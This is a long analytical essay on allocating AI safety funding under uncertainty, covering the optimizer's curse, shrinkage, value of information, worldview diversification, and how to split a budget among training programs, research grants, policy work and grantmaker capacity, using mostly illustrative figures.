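The average outcome is also higher than the central estimate of 0.05 basis points, because that estimate can be 0.5 basis points too low but never more than 0.05 too high. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average here is 0.15 basis points, three times the central estimate. So a funder needs to know whether its staff's best guesses are medians or averages, and the staff may never have considered which they are giving.

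### Probabilistic sensitivity analysis

Health economists handle uncertain inputs with probabilistic sensitivity analysis. They give each input a range of values with probabilities attached, draw one value for each at random, run the model, and repeat thousands of times. *Cost-effectiveness of nivolumab plus ipilimumab versus lenvatinib or sorafenib*, a study of liver cancer drugs in China, used 5,000 runs. It drew costs from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail and no negative values, and probabilities from a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1.

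Analysts usually present the runs as an acceptability curve, which plots the share of runs in which the option is cost-effective at each threshold. NICE asks for this share at £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. It also prefers its committees to use the average of the runs rather than the result from a single set of best guesses, unless the model is linear. For the training grant, with the same spread of errors, the price is below $10 million per basis point in 32% of runs, below $20 million in 50% and below $100 million in 86%. A funder with a bar of $100 million per basis point would have a 14% chance of overpaying.

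Analysts can also change one input at a time to see which inputs matter most, but NICE warns that this becomes less helpful for judging overall uncertainty as the number of inputs grows. They can also calculate an input's switching value, the point at which it would change the decision. At a bar of $100 million per basis point, the adoption rate could fall from one result in 20 to one in 100 before the training grant no longer met the bar. A grantmaker may find it easier to judge whether adoption is above 1% than to estimate the rate itself.

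Cost-effectiveness estimates have wide ranges even for programs with good evidence. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, from December 2023, estimated that a malaria net campaign in Uganda was 18 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, with a 25th to 75th percentile range of 7 to 27 times. *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell’s GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* found a 95% interval for cash transfers that spans a factor of ten, and called that relatively low uncertainty.

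GiveWell also points out that random draws capture only the uncertainty in the inputs someone has modeled. The forum writer who widened the ranges in the Bores estimate kept its structure, including the assumption that Congress makes 10% of the decisions that matter. In AI safety the distributions are mostly guesses too, and running 5,000 draws can make those guesses look like data.

### The optimizer's curse

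A funder that ranks 30 proposals and pays for the top one should expect it to achieve less than estimated, even if the funder's estimates are right on average. Some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and the overestimated proposals are more likely to rank first.

Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest case, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard error of 1. The highest estimate is, on average, 0.85 above the true value.

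The curse weakens when the options differ in true value, because the best one then tends to have the highest estimate. The original paper overstated how quickly it weakens, because the simulation behind some of its figures contained a mistake. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, if the true values are one standard error apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and can expect a disappointment of 0.54, rather than the 0.22 given in the paper.

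The problem gets much worse when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half the estimates had a typical error of 50 lives, and the other half had a typical error of 200. The two groups of charities were equally good on average, but a charity with a noisier estimate ranked first 93% of the time, usually wrongly. A donor who ignored the noisier half saved nearly twice as many lives as one who picked the highest estimate of all 30.

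AI safety has plenty of estimates like that. The social that topped the QARY table did so because of a very rough headcount, and the estimate that the Bores campaign cost $4.3 million per basis point assumes a newcomer would have eleven times an average member's influence. Both could be right, but it makes sense to start by checking any estimate that looks far better than the others.

Errors that all the options share, such as a common guess about what an adopted result is worth, don't change the ranking. The curse is therefore a bigger problem when a funder compares a research grant with a policy grant than when it compares two research grants.

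### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would expect of such a program before seeing the estimate. This is shrinkage, and it moves noisy estimates further than precise ones:

adjusted estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior)

w = prior spread² / (prior spread² + error²)

The prior spread is how much programs of this kind truly differ, and the error is how far the estimate tends to be from the truth. Powers of ten are a sensible scale for both because these estimates come from multiplying guesses. On this scale, a program at the benchmark scores 0, one ten times as good scores 1, and one a hundred times as good scores 2.

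In an illustrative comparison of two programs, a speculative one has an estimate of 100 times the benchmark with an error of 1.0, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A better-studied one has an estimate of 10 times the benchmark with an error of 0.25, which is less than a factor of two. The prior is the benchmark itself, with a spread of 0.5, so about two thirds of programs lie between a third of the benchmark and three times it.

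For the speculative program, w = 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2, so its score falls from 2 to 0.4, or 2.5 times the benchmark. For the better-studied program, w = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8, so its score falls from 1 to 0.8, or 6.3 times the benchmark. The better-studied program, which looked ten times worse before the adjustment, now looks 2.5 times better.

The result depends heavily on the prior spread:

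| Prior spread | Speculative program (estimate 100×) | Better-studied program (estimate 10×) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3× | 3.2× |
| 0.5 | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| 1.0 | 10× | 8.7× |

These figures are medians. A funder who cares about expected value should use averages, which favor the speculative program more than medians do because it has a longer upper tail. At a spread of 0.5, the better-studied program still comes out ahead, averaging 7.2 times the benchmark against 4.3 for the speculative one. The speculative program overtakes it once the spread passes about 0.65, and nobody knows the spread of AI safety programs precisely enough to tell 0.5 from 0.65.

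### Where a prior comes from

GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) uses a beer-rating site to explain priors. The site treated every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Three five-star reviews would raise a new beer's rating only to 3.97, while a hundred would raise it to 4.88. The site could calculate its average, but it gave no reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews over one or a hundred.

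A funder doesn't know the average either. It could compare a new fellowship with other fellowships, with all AI safety grants or with all charities, and each comparison gives a different prior. In the comments on that post, David Barry started from an estimate that one type of health charity saved a life for $100, and assumed that this put it in the top 5%. The typical charity would then spend about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of such charities covered a 10,000-fold range of cost-effectiveness, but only $260 if they covered a tenfold range.

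A funder with many past estimates can get some help from them. Andrew Gelman's *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and one he co-wrote a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can learn the prior from the whole set of options. In its simplest form:

true spread² = spread of the estimates² − error²

If a funder's past estimates have a spread of 1.1 and a typical error of 1.0, the true spread is 0.46 (again illustrative). If the error is 0.9, the true spread is 0.63, almost enough to reverse the ranking in the example. Two grantmakers could measure the error by estimating the same 30 grants independently, but they would miss any mistake they both make.

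GiveWell prefers to adjust individual inputs, because its staff find it easier to judge what effect on income is plausible than how many times better than cash a program can be. For example, it multiplies the measured effect of deworming on adult income by 0.13. It acknowledges that it can't tell whether such adjustments make its estimates more accurate, because it never observes the true effect. titotal suspects that this approach still favors uncertain programs, because GiveWell adjusts each program separately and then picks those with the highest estimates.

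### Does shrinkage punish new ideas?

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, makes the most serious objection to shrinkage. Shrinkage works for an organization with long records of its predictions and results. A new cause has no such records, so the prior is an intuition put into a formula, and the analyst doubts that ignorance can be turned into a probability distribution. A new idea will nearly always have a noisy estimate, so a funder who shrinks every estimate toward the average of familiar programs will rarely fund one.

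The objection is right about the missing data. But shrinkage lowers the estimated value of new work this much only if the funder assumes that new programs vary as little as old ones. If they vary more, the funder should use a wider prior, which raises the speculative program in the table from 2.5 times the benchmark to 10. A funder who can choose the width can get almost any ranking it wants, so it should write down the prior before it sees the proposals.

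Leaving out the prior isn't neutral either, since it amounts to assuming that programs differ without limit. A low adjusted estimate can still justify a small trial, because with a prior spread of 0.5, the speculative program has about a one-in-five chance of being truly better than the better-studied one.

### Work that may do harm

A logarithmic scale measures value in powers of ten, so it can't represent a program with negative value. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in a comment on the GiveWell post that some health programs do more harm than good. A safety funder who uses only a logarithmic scale assumes that its grants can't make things worse.

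Many people in AI safety think some grants do harm. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers developed it partly as safety work, and OpenAI later used it to help turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Critics say it made AI products far easier to sell, which drew in money and left less time to solve the harder safety problems. Defenders reply that companies wanted products that follow instructions and would soon have found a similar method, and that such models are easier to test and correct.

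The dispute is hard to settle because the benefit and the harm are both small changes in something nobody can observe. Suppose a new method lowers risk by 0.1 basis points but brings advanced AI forward by a day, and that losing a whole year of preparation would raise the risk by 50 basis points. A day then costs 0.14 basis points, so the method does net harm. If it brings AI forward by only half a day, it does net good. (The numbers are illustrative, and it is hard to imagine a study that could tell half a day from a day.)

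If another lab would have published the method six months later anyway, both the harm and the benefit of publishing it first are smaller. The other lab's work changes whether the net effect is good or bad only if it reduces one more than the other.

Making more grants of the same kind doesn't help, because if useful training methods speed up AI more than they protect anyone, that is probably true of all fifty grants. A funder can look at who would use the result. Product teams have little use for a test that detects deception, whereas a cheaper way to make models follow instructions would probably be in a product within months. Tests can also do harm by giving false confidence, but the concern about speeding up AI applies less to them.

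### What it is worth to find out

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. Suppose a program is worth $100 million with probability 0.6 and $20 million otherwise, while spending the same budget on an alternative is worth $60 million for certain. The program's expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = $68 million, so the funder should choose it.

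A funder who knew the truth first would choose the program in the good case and the alternative in the bad one, for an expected 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = $84 million. The difference, $16 million, is the expected value of perfect information:

expected value of perfect information = expected value if the funder learns the truth first − expected value of the best choice now

The value of perfect information is the chance of making the wrong choice multiplied by the cost of the mistake, here 40% of $40 million, or $16 million. An acceptability curve shows only the chance, which helps explain why *Model Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty Analysis* (Briggs, Weinstein and Fenwick, 2012) recommends reporting the value of perfect information alongside the curve.

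The $16 million is a ceiling, so the funder can turn down a $20 million study whatever its design. Real studies are worth less, mainly because they can be wrong. A study that gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whichever case is true, is worth $8 million, and one that is right 70% of the time is worth $4 million. At 60% the study is worth nothing, because even after a bad result the program would still look as good as the alternative.

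At the 20% discount rate CAIS used for research, a year's delay cuts the $84 million to $67 million, slightly less than the $68 million from acting now, so even perfect information isn't worth a year's wait in this example. The funder would do better to start the program and study it at the same time, as long as it can stop paying if the result is bad.

No study could answer some questions, such as how much each added career lowers the risk. A follow-up of rejected MATS applicants is still attractive because it needs no delay and its result would apply to every later cohort.

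### When the models disagree

Sometimes a funder has several models, no study can choose between them, and the money has to go somewhere. Suppose that in model A, technical results determine how safe AI is and clumsy rules get in the way. In model B, what governments require matters most. The table gives the basis points of risk removed by $10 million, with illustrative numbers throughout:

| Spending | Model A (80% likely) | Model B (20% likely) | Weighted average |
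|---|---|---|---|
| All on research | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| All on policy | −0.1 | 3.0 | 0.52 |
| 80% research, 20% policy | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

**Averaging over models** means weighting each result by the probability that its model is right, which favors policy here. This is correct if the probabilities are, but an unlikely model with a large enough estimate will determine the result. Lowering model B's probability from 20% to 15% makes research the better choice, and few people could say which of those figures they believe. The analyst at Coverage Critic, estimating the probability of a far-off technology, went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and then settled on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

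**Worldview diversification** divides the money among the views a funder finds plausible. An early version appears in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy. GiveWell was then looking seriously at animal suffering, global catastrophes, intellectual property law and global health, without first deciding how much an animal's suffering matters compared with a person's.

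Splitting the money in the example protects the funder from a very bad result under either model. The strongest objection is that splitting is expected to do less good than putting everything into policy, given the funder's own probabilities. In model A, the policy money also undoes some of what the research money achieved. The objection is much weaker if each extra million does less good than the one before, as it usually does for a large funder. A donor with $50,000 has much less reason to split it.

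**Cluster thinking**, Karnofsky's own answer to this uncertainty, looks at a decision from several angles, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the track record of similar projects, and limits the weight of any that are uncertain. The usual method, which he calls sequence thinking, puts every consideration into one chain of estimates and accepts the result. Under cluster thinking, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times better.

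GiveWell illustrates the difference with a vaccine charity and a charity that researches space colonization. A sequence thinker cuts the estimated value of the space charity by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which divides it by 8,000, but the space charity still ranks higher because the original estimate was so large. A cluster thinker picks vaccines because several solid reasons favor them and only one doubtful calculation favors space.

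In the budget example, a cluster thinker would weigh the 3.0 in model B against what experienced policy people think and how similar campaigns have gone. The strongest objection to cluster thinking is that nobody else can check the weights, so a grantmaker can use them to defend whatever they already wanted to do. Karnofsky accepts that the method is hard to explain and tends to resist strange new ideas. He admits he first dismissed some ideas he now considers extremely important, including some about global catastrophic risks. A funder that relied on cluster thinking alone might never have taken AI safety seriously. Karnofsky compromises by using explicit chains of reasoning to find and discuss ideas, and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

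**Robust choice** means picking an option that does acceptably well under every plausible model. In the example, that is the 80–20 split, because its worst result is 0.38, compared with 0.1 for research alone and −0.1 for policy alone. Noah Haber, who won a prize in a contest for critiques of GiveWell, proposed a milder version, which ranks programs by the 20th percentile of their estimated cost-effectiveness instead of the best guess. GiveWell declined, partly because it had already discounted its inputs and would be correcting for the same doubt twice.

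A safety funder has a stronger reason to reject Haber's rule. A policy campaign with a 2% chance of success achieves nothing at the 20th percentile, or even at the 90th, so it would score zero under the rule however valuable success would be. Most long-shot research would score zero too. The funder could keep the part of the rule that deals with harm, turning down projects that would do serious damage under at least one plausible model, and accept that many of the projects it funds will fail.

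## Dividing a budget among the three options

Most large funders pay for training, research grants and policy work, and have to decide how much each should get. That depends on what the next million spent on each option would achieve, given what all funders have already spent on it. The next million may achieve much less than the first did.

### Equal returns on the last dollar

Suppose the last $1 million a funder puts into research lowers risk by 0.05 basis points, and the last $1 million it puts into policy lowers risk by 0.08. Moving $1 million from research to policy then gains about 0.03. The funder should keep moving money until no move helps. At that point, the last dollar does equal good in every option that gets any money:

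marginal value of training = marginal value of research grants = marginal value of policy work

An option should get nothing if its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar in the others. The table shows the basis points of risk removed by each successive $10 million (illustrative numbers):

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
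| Policy work | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Training | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With $50 million, the best plan is to fund the five $10 million blocks that remove the most risk. These are $30 million of research, $10 million of policy and $10 million of training, which together remove 3.7 basis points. Spending everything on research removes only 2.8, even though research has the best return on its first $10 million. A mixed portfolio usually does better because returns on each option diminish as it gets more money.

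The columns include money from all funders, so the mix is right for the field but not necessarily for each donor. If other funders have already spent that $50 million, the next $10 million should all go to policy. A small donor can't noticeably change any of these returns, so they should normally give everything to the option with the highest return.

Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, objects to considering only what the next dollar buys, because this rewards organizations for putting their best work at risk. Suppose a group has one project worth 10 units and another worth 3, and enough reserves to pay for one of them. A grant buys 3 units if the group pays for the better project itself, but appears to buy 10 if the group leaves that project unfunded. A funder can avoid rewarding this by asking what the group would actually cut without the grant.

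### Posts, mentors and adopters

The three options are partly complements, meaning that more of one makes the others more valuable, but the table treats them as independent. A trained researcher needs a job and usually a mentor, and somebody has to adopt their results.

Adding a researcher may cost MATS $134,000, and 4.5 useful years of pay and computing cost about another $700,000. Training is therefore only 16% of the total for a funder who pays for both training and salaries. The field as a whole can spend a larger share on training because companies and universities pay many of the salaries, but only as long as they keep hiring. The shortage of people to supervise newcomers can limit training even more than hiring does.

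Adoption multiplies the value of research. If a program produces ten results and developers adopt one in twenty, raising the adoption rate to one in ten adds half an adopted result. If research grants double the output to twenty results, the same increase in the adoption rate adds one adopted result. The equal-returns rule still applies, but the funder has to recalculate each option's return when another option's budget changes.

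### Scarce projects, then scarce money

The best use of the next dollar also depends on what the field is short of, which has changed several times. When Mowshowitz first evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, he struggled to find enough that were worth funding. The field had more money than good projects, so a major problem was how to use that money to produce new researchers, and training programs were an obvious way to do it.

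By July 2023, funding had become the constraint on alignment research, according to *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a post based mostly on conversations with grantmakers. A commenter blamed the collapse of FTX, whose generous funding had drawn people into the field. The post concluded that grants for training and recruitment now made "a lot less sense". New trainees would have had to compete for funding with existing researchers who were already short of it.

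Even then, some people thought the real shortage was of grantmakers. One commenter had heard this from Open Philanthropy staff at a conference. Another replied that Open Philanthropy had raised its funding bar after the collapse, as a funder short of money would. Both shortages could have been real, since a large foundation can run out of staff time while a small fund runs out of cash.

When Mowshowitz returned as an evaluator in 2024, there were more than twice as many applications, their quality was higher, and nearly all the applicants wanted to expand (*The Big Nonprofits Post*, 2024). In 2025 Mowshowitz gave talent programs low priority because there was plenty of direct work to fund and other donors seemed likely to cover training. But Mowshowitz noted that money from OpenAI and Anthropic employees would strengthen the case for bringing in more people.

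Funding has roughly tripled in a year, and the most prominent complaint now is that there are too few people to give it away. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit that also makes grants, considers only researchers whom experts have nominated, citing "limited evaluation capacity" on its *Grantmaking* page.

### What another grantmaker is worth

Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, makes the strongest claim of this kind in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He expects a new grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that grantmaker, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The most time-consuming work is creating new organizations, which means identifying a gap, finding a founder and helping them start. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals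 to free up staff for this work.

Scott Alexander doubted that the money had to wait. He could name five organizations, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary evaluators (sometimes including him) to look into applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this approach works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop using it.

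Muehlhauser gave four reasons a good group might still have a funding gap. It may want money from other donors, its extra work may fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, it may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or it may be waiting for an investigation. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications, which takes much less time than creating organizations.

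The second reason is hard to reconcile with the claim that the money would otherwise be spent later. If a year's delay makes research 20% less valuable, a grant made today at 85% of the bar does more good than a grant at the bar made next year. A funder with idle money should therefore lower its bar for grants that take little time to check. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, thinks funders have already become less rigorous than they were a year ago.

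Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, disputed the claim by estimating grantmakers' workload. He argued that if about 1,400 people work in AI safety and 50 are full-time grantmakers, each grantmaker covers 28 people, or about three organizations of ten. He added that many of the 1,400 work at AI companies and need no grants, and that renewals should be quick. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the number of people who could work in the field with funding was more relevant. Abramovitch answered that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, perhaps grantmakers should run projects themselves.

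Muehlhauser's lower figure of $30 million overstates the value of a hire, because colleagues would have made some of those grants anyway. The figure is close to the field's average, since about $1.8 billion shared among 50 grantmakers is $36 million each. If hiring only gets $30 million out a year sooner, the gain at a 20% discount rate is worth $6 million. If colleagues would have granted half of that money on time, the gain is $3 million, which is still many times a salary.

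The gain could be much larger if new grantmakers create excellent organizations that would never have existed otherwise. Aaron Scher thinks the field has lots of money and few strong applicants. He considers whether new grantmakers can create such organizations the key question, and he had seen no evidence that would justify confidence. Muehlhauser reports strong success so far, but the post gives no success rate.

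Commenters also asked why Coefficient Giving leaves positions empty instead of hiring the runner-up. Muehlhauser answered that managers' time is scarce too, so the organization won't hire below its standard. More than 1,500 people applied, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted, but it's unclear how many of them could do the job.

### Ranking grants by the hour

When both money and grantmakers' time are scarce, a funder can rank grants by what an hour of investigation gains:

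net gain per hour = grant size × (good per dollar − good done by the funder's last dollar) / hours

Open Philanthropy's grant list includes about $140,000 for ML4Good's bootcamps, $460,000 for a group running a European policy fellowship, and $1.56 million for the research group Timaeus. The table uses these grant sizes and sets the good done by the funder's last dollar at 1. The figures for hours and good per dollar are illustrative, as is the entire last row.

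| Grant | Size | Good per dollar | Hours | Net gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootcamps | $140,000 | 2.0 | 30 | $4,700 |
| Policy fellowship | $460,000 | 1.5 | 40 | $5,800 |
| Research group | $1,560,000 | 1.2 | 40 | $7,800 |
| New policy group the grantmaker has to create | $3,000,000 | 1.8 | 400 | $6,000 |

The bootcamps do the most good per dollar but the least per hour, and the reverse is true of the research group. If half of all attempts to create a new group fail before any money goes out, the research group's figure falls to $3,000 an hour, the lowest of the three.

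Ranking grants by value per hour of assessment favors large grants to established groups. A commenter on the 2023 post calculated that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants averaged about $1.3 million in 2022, and the Long-Term Future Fund's about $38,000. If grants from each took equally long to assess, Open Philanthropy would have moved about 34 times as much money per hour. Small donors with time to spare may therefore find good small grants that large funders have reasonably ignored.

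### How two funders divide their money

At Coefficient Giving, one investigator examines a proposal, sometimes reworks it with the applicant, and seeks conditional approval. The grants team then checks the legal details, and Coefficient Giving formally recommends the grant to a donor. When it was called Open Philanthropy, the organization described checking in about every six months and investigating again before renewing a grant. Its bar for funding is supposed to equalize returns across areas, because a grant that clears it in one area should displace one that falls short in another. But this only works if investigators in different areas judge value on the same scale.

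The Survival and Flourishing Fund builds the equal-returns rule into software called the S-process. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators in three groups advised Jaan Tallinn. Each evaluator specified how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do and how that value would fall as the applicant received more. Tallinn likewise specified how much he valued following each evaluator's advice with the first dollar and with later ones. The software then gives out money in small steps. At each step, it finds the evaluator whose advice Tallinn values most at that point, gives the money to the applicant that evaluator values most, and updates the values.

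In a small example, two equally trusted evaluators, A and B, take turns giving $100,000 until they have spent $1 million. Each $100,000 an applicant receives from either evaluator lowers its value to both by 1, to a minimum of zero.

| Applicant | First-dollar value to A | First-dollar value to B | Result of taking turns | Result of averaging the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | 10 | 5 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
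| Policy group | 2 | 9 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Training program | 6.5 | 4 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Evaluator A gives the first four turns to research, which lowers research's value to 6, and then switches to training, which A values at 6.5. Evaluator B gives all five turns to policy. The policy group gets the most money even though A rates it low, because an applicant needs only one enthusiastic evaluator. The training program, which both evaluators think is fairly good, does better if the funder averages their ratings first. In 2025 the fund added a simulated evaluator that uses the average, and that evaluator directed about a tenth of the money.

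The real results show how much evaluators' choices differ. The fund recommended $289,000 for MATS, all from one group of evaluators, and $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, all from another. Groups that recommended nothing for a program may still have liked it but seen that it was already getting enough.

The fund also simulates where extra money would go. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), an extra $5 million would have included $90,000 for MATS, $220,000 for METR and $90,000 for the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety. If the extra money were $15 million instead, those amounts would rise to $220,000, $1.21 million and $840,000. So a funder can't assume that the next $10 million should be split the same way as the first $5 million. But the fund used a slightly different rule for that $10 million, which may explain part of the shift.

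Money seems to have been scarcer than good projects in these rounds. The fund's list of announcements shows that it gave out more than it had forecast in every round from the second half of 2022 through 2025.

### One million dollars for each option

The estimates for training, grants and policy can go into one model. For training, it is fairest to include the later salaries, since a grant also pays a salary:

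training cost per useful year = cost per added researcher / useful years + a year's pay and computing

For grants, funders can use the earlier formula, which divides the cost of a year of work by the share of that work that would not have happened without the grant.

A MATS place costs $40,800, 80% of participants enter the field, and a year's pay and computing costs $156,000. The other inputs are ranges, and several are judgments or came from illustrative examples:

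| Input | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alumni in the field who needed the program | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Useful years per career, starting in one year | 1.0 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| Share of grant-funded work that would not have happened otherwise | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Basis points removed per research year | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Cost of a basis point through policy | $75M | $56M | $4.3M |

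The useful years correspond to a 50%, 20% and 3% yearly chance that research stops mattering. The value of a research year is the value of the next researcher spread over five years, and its range covers AI replacing human researchers at one end and human judgment becoming the bottleneck at the other. The policy prices come from the Bores estimates and the illustrative testing-law campaign. With these inputs, $1 million buys:

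| Option | Research years added | Basis points, central | Basis points, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, including salaries | 4.4 (1.5 to 5.8) | 0.09 | 0.003 to 0.6 |
| Research grants | 3.2 (1.6 to 6.4) | 0.06 | 0.003 to 0.6 |
| Policy work | none counted | 0.018 | 0.013 to 0.23 |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so the order of the central estimates means very little. The policy range looks narrower only because it is based on one election and one hypothetical campaign, and it leaves out the chance that a rule does harm.

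Training falls below grants when too few participants needed the program. The break-even share depends on how much of the grant-funded work would have happened anyway and how long human research stays useful:

| Share of grant-funded work that would not have happened otherwise | 3% yearly chance that research stops mattering | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 50% | 4% | 9% | 33% |
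| 75% | 12% | 27% | 98% |

For training to beat research grants at the central values, only 9% of its alumni in the field need to owe their careers to it. If three quarters of the grant-funded work depends on the grant, the threshold is 27%, which is above the online course's 19% and below AI Safety Camp's 38%. If all of the work depends on the grant, training can't beat the grant, because each year of funding already buys a full year of additional work.

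The model assumes that newcomers are as productive as grantees. If newcomers produce less than 73% as much over their careers, the order also reverses, and grants rank higher at the central values.

If someone else pays the salaries, spending the full $1 million on training adds about 14 research years. This drops to 4.7 if the people the program adds displace others, so that the field gains only a third of a researcher for each one. Training does worse than grants if the field gains less than 0.23 of a researcher per person added, which is likely if the number of posts is fixed.

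At the central values, policy work beats grants if it costs less than about $16 million per basis point. Neyman's launch-day estimate for Bores is well below that threshold, but the versions that assume a less influential Bores are above it. To meet the threshold, the $2 million testing-law campaign would have to raise the law's chance of passing by about 11 percentage points instead of 3.

Policy would also come out ahead if research were worth less. Grants and policy are equal when a research year is worth about 0.0056 basis points, which is roughly what the logarithmic model gives for a field of 5,000 people instead of 1,500. Policy is also ahead if research's 10% chance of success applies only to worlds where AI would otherwise go wrong, and those worlds have a 20% probability. None of these changes affects how training ranks against grants, because both are measured in the same research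 years.

Accounting for grantmakers' time could change the ranking again. At $156,000 each, $1 million pays for about six individual researchers, and each needs a separate investigation. A training program or an established policy group can use the whole $1 million after a single investigation.
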